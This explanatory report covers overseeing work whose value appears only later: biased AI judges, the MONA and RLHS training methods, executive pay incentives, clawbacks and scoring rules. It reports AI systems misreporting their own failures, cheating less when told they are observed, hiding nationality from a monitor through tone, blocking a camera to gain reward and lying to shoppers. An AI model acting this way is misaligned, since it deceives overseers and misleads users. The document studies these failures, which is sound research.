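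Models' bias towards their own work seems to be growing. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and only three had become stronger, including judges' preference for their own output and the tendency to praise whatever the user prefers. An older preference for AI-written abstracts had faded and even reversed, so models may be biased towards their own work without favouring AI writing in general. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues also studied 20 models and found that greater capability does not reduce the bias and can make it worse.

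Using a different model as the judge may not be enough, because the two models may lack the same skills. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D image that GPT-5.5 had faked. A judge would have to open the project and inspect the shapes to catch the fake, and a model that can't reliably use the software won't do that.

Judging research ideas requires forecasting whether they will prove true and useful. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A model trained on the scientists' ratings did better, but it may copy their bias towards ideas that resembled their own.

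A human judge may also rely too much on what an agent reports about its work. In an earlier round of Epoch's tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that GPT-6 Astra had set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only its report could easily have believed this claim.

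*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a short investigation, which its author calls very tentative, of runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 described its work so convincingly that peralice at first blamed the grader, but the model had given numbers that differed from the ones in its code. In one test environment, it cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment measured agents' behaviour. A judge who relied on the 7% figure would greatly underestimate how often the model cheats without that notice.

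### Rewarding each step by the overseer's forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to stop an agent from setting up later tricks, even if its overseer wouldn't recognise them. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA instead maximises

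reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. It serves the same purpose as a critic's value estimate, but it must not depend on what happens after the action. If an action helps in a way the overseer didn't foresee, the agent gets no credit for it.

Farquhar and colleagues support this with a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. An ordinary agent has control incentives over present and future states and rewards. A MONA agent has them over the present state, reward and approval, but not over future states or rewards, because nothing that happens later affects its score for the present action.

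The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action. The theorem also covers only the incentives this training creates, so a model may have learned to scheme in some other way.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, giving ordinary training the same rewards for each step.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. Suppose the tests earn 1 point either way, and the program then earns 0.6 on thorough tests or 1 on easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours easy tests, which lead to a total of 2 instead of 1.6. MONA gives the test-writing step 1 point in both cases, so it favours neither kind of test, and the tests' quality depends on the model's existing tendencies.

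In the experiment, the model given ordinary training wrote easy tests and programs that passed them but did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA wrote programs that scored lower on its own tests and higher on the thorough ones. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which may have affected what it learned.

In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to lend. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

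After ordinary training, the model made more "correct" decisions than it could have without knowing nationality, yet a monitor almost never found nationality in its summaries. The model had encoded nationality in their tone. One teacher had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary focused on her low debt-to-income ratio, but when it described her as English, the summary warned that her margin was extremely low. Changing applicants' nationalities greatly reduced this model's performance but had no effect on the model trained with MONA, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

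The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. The agent gained 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps, the agent scores 0.90. If blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes takes 25 steps, it scores 1.75. Agents that optimised over long horizons learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box.

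The researchers then made the approval less accurate. When it was very noisy, an agent that looked only one step ahead no longer did well, but one with an intermediate horizon still completed the task without blocking the camera.

### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer might try to improve the forecast by seeing what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and based the approval on the quality of the resulting decision. The summarising model soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because the frozen copy detected it and made decisions that scored better.

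The frozen copy wasn't learning, so the two models could not have developed a code together. The copy already reacted to tone, and that was enough. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on the plan's real consequences.

A better forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer used a prediction market, where traders bet on how well each decision will score, a trader might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score. The overseer would see only the market's favourable forecast and approve the summary. Paying the traders for accuracy wouldn't help, because their forecast would be correct.

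MONA also limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a mistake would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought more monitoring was a better answer. They developed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to check.

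MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The overseer has to divide the work into steps it can judge, but even a single false sentence to a customer may be too hard to judge.

### Showing the judge what happens next

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address false statements like this by giving the judge more information about outcomes. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. When people rate advice before acting on it, they have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself may mislead them.

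The researchers distinguish two estimates of the advice's value:

- The *foresight value* is the benefit the user should expect if the world is as they believe it to be after the conversation.
- The *hindsight value* is the benefit they should expect if the world is as a separate simulator predicts.

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic. It can't raise the hindsight value in this way if the simulator never sees the conversation, although the user's beliefs still affect what they buy.

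In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a shopper choosing among three products. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the shopper could not. A larger language model played the shopper and simulated the outcome. For each type of advice, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers for training and another 1,000 for checking the results.

They also measured the real benefit to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that didn't meet the shopper's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $800, a shopper who pays $1,000 for another suitable one scores 0.8.

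When the simulated shoppers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction but reduced the real benefit to below zero. In one example, the shopper wanted 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions had. The chatbot said that two of them did. A chatbot trained on ratings given after the simulated purchase correctly said that none did.

With these later ratings, satisfaction and real benefit rose together, and the average benefit ended above zero. The method also improved advice about restaurants and courses. Training with it only on shopping advice improved results on separate tests of truthfulness, while RLHF made those results worse. In a study with human participants, the method increased both satisfaction and real benefit.

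These outcomes were unusually easy to simulate because the researchers had written down each product's features. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to distort the user's beliefs, as long as the chatbot can't influence the simulator. But training could still exploit the simulator's errors. For example, if the simulation ends a week after the purchase, a television that breaks after two years looks like a good buy, and training may favour chatbots that recommend it.

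### Which judge is harder to mislead?

Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS but reject its use of outcomes for future superhuman models. They would keep outcomes out of the judgement and use other oversight to catch single misleading steps. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, think a judge's unaided forecast is too easy to influence. The table shows how the two methods would handle some of the cases above.

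| Case | MONA's overseer | Judge who sees a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes easy tests so that its program will pass | Gives no extra reward for the later pass | May reward it, if the simulation shows only that the program passed |
| An agent blocks a camera to score twice | Gives no reward for the later score | May reward it, if the simulation counts points as the camera does |
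| A chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution | Rewards it if the overseer believes the claim | Penalises it if the simulation shows the real resolution |
| A chatbot recommends a television that breaks after two years | Rewards it unless the overseer foresees the fault | Rewards it if the simulation ends too soon |

MONA is therefore the better choice when an agent can tamper with the results but its individual steps are easy to judge. Simulated outcomes are better when the agent's words are persuasive but their consequences are easy to check.

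For long-run value, the source of the simulation may matter most. A pension fund considering a toll road could show its investment committee thirty years of simulated traffic. But if the seller supplied the traffic model, the committee would only be seeing the seller's forecast in more convincing detail.

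## Tying forecasts and pay to realised outcomes

An owner who can't tell whether a forecast is honest could wait and pay people according to what happens. Few companies wait long enough to do that. Companies usually tie top managers' pay to the share price, which is available every day and reflects investors' forecasts of profits many years ahead. According to Lambert (2006), most corporate managers believe, or at least act as if they believe, that their highest aim is to maximise the share price.

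A manager who sells shares today receives the price in cash, but that price is still an estimate of the company's value, made by people the manager can influence.

### Borrowing from next year's earnings

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers may sacrifice long-run value even when they can't systematically fool investors. Many economists used to argue that a high share price and long-run value were the same goal because managers couldn't fool investors in this way.

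In his model, a company's earnings mix lasting changes with one-off luck, and nobody can observe the two separately. So when earnings rise, investors raise their forecasts for all later years a little. Managers can add to this year's earnings by giving up larger earnings next year, in ways investors can't see. For example, they might spend less on looking after customers, some of whom then leave.

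Each manager sells a fraction π of their shares at the current price and keeps the rest. They make a hidden investment only if its return is at least h, where

1 + h = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here r is the discount rate, and α is how much investors raise their forecast of each later year's earnings when this year's earnings rise by 1. If the one-off part of earnings has twenty times the variance of the yearly lasting change, α is 0.2.

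Suppose that r is 8%, α is 0.2, and a manager who owns the whole company sells 10% of it. Adding 1 to this year's earnings pays the manager a dividend of 1 and raises the company's price by 0.2/0.08, or 2.5. The manager gains 1 plus a tenth of 2.5, which is 1.25. The manager will own only 90% of the company next year, so a loss of 1.50 that year costs the manager 0.9 × 1.50/1.08, which is also 1.25. The manager therefore gives up any hidden investment that returns less than 50%, even though those returning more than 8% would benefit the company.

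Investors allow for this. Suppose they expect managers to add 5 to this year's earnings, so they treat a reported 105 as 100. If a manager stops inflating earnings and reports 100, investors will treat it as 95 and the share price will fall, so every manager keeps inflating. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, since both sides would be better off if managers could commit to honesty and investors could believe them.

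The model applies to investments that outsiders can't easily see, such as good service or low prices that win loyal customers. Cutting a new factory is much harder to hide. The pressure is also weaker at a young company whose value depends on an unfinished product, because investors can infer little about its future from its current earnings. If α is 0.04 instead of 0.2, the required return in the example falls from 50% to 26%.

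Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers act short-sightedly when they care too little about the share price. He pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, which suggests that investors reward it. Stein replied that this doesn't show managers invest enough, because if they approved only projects that return more than 50%, each announcement would be especially good news.

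Stein also describes the case of Analog Devices, an American chip maker that financed young technology firms through a subsidiary. Analog's own earnings didn't include these firms' losses until accounting rules changed in 1985. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's spending on its own research kept growing. The rule change may have caused the fall, but a shortage of good firms to back could also explain it.

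### When the share price is too high

Stein's investors are right on average, but Jensen (2005), in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, considers companies whose shares cost far more than they are worth. He argues that this overvaluation sets off organisational forces that almost inevitably destroy part or all of a company's core value. His examples include Enron, the telecoms companies WorldCom and Nortel, and the online toy seller eToys.

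The business in the earlier terminal-value example is worth 200 if its payments grow at 3% a year, but investors who expect growth of 5.5% will pay 400. If the managers report growth of 3%, the price may halve. They can report faster growth for a while by cutting investment that outsiders can't see, overpaying for other companies or falsifying the accounts, all of which can damage the business. Giving these managers more shares would increase what they lose by reporting honestly, and Jensen knew of no simple solution to this problem.

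### What chief executives do when their shares vest

Companies often pay executives in shares that they can't sell until a set date, when the shares *vest*. The median wait is three years, or four for options to buy shares. Many chief executives sell soon after vesting, so they have a reason to want a high share price that month.

Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, used these dates to study the effects of short-term incentives. The amount that vests in a given month depends mostly on grants made years earlier, so current business conditions are unlikely to explain both the vesting and the company's decisions. They collected about 280,000 monthly records of American chief executives, mostly from 2006 to 2015, and looked at share buybacks and acquisitions of other companies, two decisions that often raise the share price.

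The table shows the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the value of vesting shares and options. Returns are relative to the stock market.

| | Buybacks | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in an average month | 24.5% | 5.7% |
| Change in that chance | +1.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Change in return, first year afterwards | −0.44 points | −0.25 points |
| Change in return, second year afterwards | −0.44 points | −0.24 points |

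A buyback helps the remaining shareholders if the company pays less than its shares are worth. When more of the chief executive's shares were vesting, buybacks tended to come after the share price had risen and before weaker returns, the opposite of what we would expect if the shares had been underpriced. Chief executives also tended to sell their own shares shortly after a buyback. Acquisitions made when more shares were vesting were more likely to lead to goodwill write-downs, which suggests that the company had paid too much.

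The effects are small. The extra buybacks come to about $6 million a year at companies worth $5.5 billion on average. Among companies in the top fifth for vesting, those that bought back shares lagged similar companies by 1.0% to 1.6% in the second year.

The results also cast doubt on Stein's assumption that investors allow for managers' incentives. If investors did, the share price would adjust when the company announced its decision, and later returns wouldn't be predictably lower. Edmans and colleagues suggest that investors overlook vesting dates because the information is hard to assemble. The researchers also cite an earlier comparison of two groups of companies. The first group narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, helped by low spending on research or advertising or by favourable accounting. The second did the opposite and narrowly missed. The first group did 2% to 4% better in the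 short term but 15% to 41% worse over the next three years.

Better disclosure might help investors notice. On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed a table that would follow each executive's share award from grant to vesting, as WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) explains. But the table would show each award's status only once a year, whereas Edmans and colleagues found effects from month to month. Most companies would also report on two executives instead of five.

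Another response is to make executives wait longer for their shares. In 2018 Britain's corporate governance code raised the minimum wait from three years to five. The following year, the US Council of Institutional Investors suggested that shares might begin to vest after five years and finish after ten, even if the executive has left. A longer wait gives bad decisions more time to show up in the share price, but the executive still wants the price to be high on the vesting date.

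### Holding back pay until the evidence arrives

Companies can also delay cash bonuses. With *deferral*, the company pays a bonus in instalments over several years. A *bonus bank* holds a manager's unpaid bonuses, and the company deducts money from it if results disappoint. With a *clawback*, the company takes back money already paid to the manager.

Suppose a manager forecasts that a project will gain the company 100. The forecast earns the manager a bonus of 10, payable in three equal yearly instalments. The gain turns out to be 40, so the bonus should have been 4.

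| When the company learns the truth | Already paid | Still due | Overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first payment | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| After the first payment | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| After the second payment | 6.67 | 0 | 2.67 |
| After the third payment | 10 | 0 | 6 |

If the company learns the truth after the first payment, it pays another 0.67 and has lost nothing. After the third payment, it has paid all 10, and only a clawback can recover the extra 6. The delay therefore has to be longer than the evidence takes to arrive. Three years might be enough for a shop's first sales figures, but not for one of Enron's twenty-year gas contracts.

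A bonus bank can also encourage new exaggeration. A manager who expects to lose 6 from the account can offset the loss by forecasting a gain of 60 on another project. The deductions are reliable only if someone other than the manager measures the results, or if the results are cash the company has received.

### What American clawbacks have recovered

After the financial crisis, a 2010 American law called for companies to recover pay that executives had received because of incorrect accounts. The SEC adopted the detailed rule in October 2022, and according to Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful*, the stock exchanges' matching requirements took effect a year later. If a company corrects its past accounts, it must work out whether executives received too much incentive pay in the previous three years and normally recover any excess. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery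 Rule* (2026) explains that this applies even if the error was an honest mistake.

The sums have been small so far. Ervine (2026), in *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks*, summarises pay consultant Mark Borges's survey of company disclosures. Of 118 companies that reported checking whether they had overpaid executives, 19 had to recover money. The total was $9.8 million, and the median recovery was $193,000. Two companies waived repayment, one because it couldn't contact its former executives.

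University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) gives the example of the department store Macy's, which misclassified more than $150 million of delivery costs over three years and later recovered $600,000 in bonuses.

A rule that recovers little may still deter errors. The same article describes a study that compared American companies that had to introduce a clawback policy with those that already had one, using data from 2019 to 2024. The first group hired more accountants and paid higher audit fees. The study found no sign that they raised chief executives' pay to compensate for the risk or moved away from performance-based pay. Corrections often take years to appear, so it is too early to say whether the companies' accounts have become more accurate.

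*Financial restatements drop 18%* (Hood, 2026) reports that American companies corrected their accounts 18% less often in 2025 than in 2024. Corrections had already been declining for a long time, so it is hard to attribute the drop to the rule. The rule also gives executives a new reason not to admit an error, since a correction may cost them money.

The rule's main weakness for forecasts of long-run value is that it applies only to accounting errors. An estimate that was reasonable at the time but later turns out wrong doesn't count as an error, so the company doesn't correct its past accounts. In the earlier bridge example, managers whose cost forecast was honest would keep the bonuses they earned on the early profit. The rule also excludes shares that vest only with time, even if the executive sold them at an inflated price.

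### Paying someone else to forecast

Another option is for a company to hire a forecaster with no stake in the project, rather than rely on the person who wants it, and pay the forecaster for accuracy. Rasmusen (1992) cites a survey of large American companies in which 80% of respondents thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of these, 37% thought the exaggeration was intentional.

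A *scoring rule* sets the payment according to the forecast and what then happens. The rule is *proper* if the forecaster can't expect to earn more by reporting anything other than what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report would earn less on average. Paying a flat $5 is proper but useless, because a careless forecaster gets the same amount. One strictly proper rule is the quadratic score:

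score = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − (sum of the squared probabilities)

Suppose a forecaster believes that a project has a 70% chance of making a profit. Reporting 70% earns 0.82 if the project makes a profit and 0.02 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.58. Reporting 90% would earn 0.98 or −0.62, for an average of 0.50. Reporting 50% would also earn 0.50.

Tying a forecaster's pay to the outcome works when the forecast doesn't affect what happens, as with tomorrow's weather. But a company that uses forecasts to choose between projects can score only the forecast for the project it chooses, because nobody finds out how the rejected one would have done. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that forecasters can profit from lying in this situation.

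Suppose a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever the forecaster says is more likely to make a profit. The forecaster believes that solar has a 60% chance and wind a 10% chance. An honest report leads the company to choose solar, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.52. If the forecaster instead says that solar has no chance, the company chooses wind, and the expected score is 0.82. The expected score is higher because wind, with a 90% chance of failing, is easier to predict than solar.

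The same problem occurs in *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each possible action, the company acts on the final forecasts, and the market pays each trader for improving the forecast of the chosen action. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who must hire one of two developers. The market's forecast is that developer A has a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B has an 80% chance. A trader agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the trader is honest, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing. By pretending that B's chance is below 70%, the trader can get A hired and collect a reward for correcting the forecast for A.

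### Giving every option a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, set out a remedy. The company gives every action some chance of being chosen, and divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the action it took:

payment = score / probability of choosing that action

They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each test. If students know which question the assistant usually marks, they will neglect the others. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked, every question matters equally to the students.

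Suppose the company chooses the project that looks better 95% of the time and the other project 5% of the time. It then divides the chosen project's score by the probability of choosing that project, so the less promising project's score is multiplied by 20 and the better-looking one's by 1/0.95. The forecaster's average payment is the sum of both scores, whichever project they recommend, because 0.05 × 20 and 0.95 × (1/0.95) both equal 1. With the beliefs above, an honest forecaster earns 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34 on average, while one who says that solar has no chance earns only 0.62.

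The researchers also proved that a decision market can't guarantee honesty in this way if any action has no chance of being chosen, because a forecaster would lose nothing by lying about an action that the company will never take.

The remedy makes the payments very uneven. Suppose each point is worth $1,000. When the company chooses solar, the honest forecaster gets about $716 if it makes a profit and $295 if it doesn't. When the company chooses wind, they get $19,600 if it loses money, as they expect, and owe $12,400 if it makes a profit. A lower chance of choosing wind means fewer bad decisions but more variable pay:

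| Chance of choosing wind | Its score is multiplied by | Standard deviation of the payment | Company's chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $790 | 35% |
| 5% | 20 | $4,070 | 57.5% |
| 1% | 100 | $9,420 | 59.5% |

The average payment is $1,340 in every row, but a forecaster who dislikes risk would want a higher average to accept the terms in the last row. The company must also be able to afford the largest payment, which grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

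In return, the company sometimes has to invest in a project it expects to fail. That may be acceptable for a website that can try a design on a few users, and it provides data on options the company would otherwise never test. A pension fund could hardly buy the worse of two toll roads because a random draw selected it. If the forecaster expects the fund to ignore the draw, the incentive to be honest disappears.

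Chen and colleagues also describe a method that needs no random choice. The company asks a single expert to recommend an action and pays according to the result. If it pays $1,000 for a profit and nothing for a loss, the expert expects $600 from recommending solar and $100 from recommending wind, so they recommend solar. But the company doesn't learn how likely a profit is, so it can't tell whether the better project is worth the money.

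Both methods assume that the expert doesn't care which action the company takes. Boutilier (2012) studied experts who do. If the forecaster hopes for a $50,000 contract to run the wind farm, a score worth about $1,000 won't keep them honest. Boutilier adds a payment that makes up for what the expert loses when the company chooses something else. This payment is easiest to set when the company knows exactly what each choice is worth to the expert.

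### Long waits, luck and manipulated results

Long delays weaken the incentive from any payment for accuracy. At a discount rate of 8%, a promise of $1,000 in thirty years is worth only about $99 today. A pension fund could instead score a toll-road forecast on the first five years of traffic, but early traffic is itself a surrogate for the road's long-run value. The people who made a forecast may also leave before anyone can check it. Edmans and colleagues cite two studies which found that chief executives are more likely to leave when their shares vest.

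Luck matters too, so a single result is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Suppose each project has a 60% chance of success, and one forecaster honestly says 60% while another exaggerates and says 70%. Under the quadratic score, the exaggerator does better whenever a project succeeds, and so is ahead after one project 60% of the time. The honest forecaster would need nearly 400 independent projects to have about a 98% chance of a higher total score.

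Profits can also change for reasons that no manager controls or foresees. After the courts struck down many of President Trump's tariffs in 2026, the government began refunding the money. Faturechi and McMillan (2026), in *These Companies Are Using Trump's Tariff Refunds for Executive Bonuses*, report that the toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker is due at least $298 million and is using refunds for bonuses. The tariffs may have reduced earlier bonuses, but neither that reduction nor the later increase would reflect how well managers had run the company. A board can exclude such windfalls, but it then has to judge what counts as luck, and managers will argue for excluding bad luck.

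Finally, people can manipulate the result. A fund manager can choose which companies to sell, and so which valuations are tested against a sale price. MONA excludes outcomes from its approval because an agent may have tampered with them. A manager with a fixed payment date can also raise profits before that date at the expense of later years, as in Stein's model. Suppose a toll road's manager earns a share of its profits for ten years. Skipping repairs that cost 10 in the last year raises that year's profit by 10, even if the road then costs 15 to fix in the eleventh.
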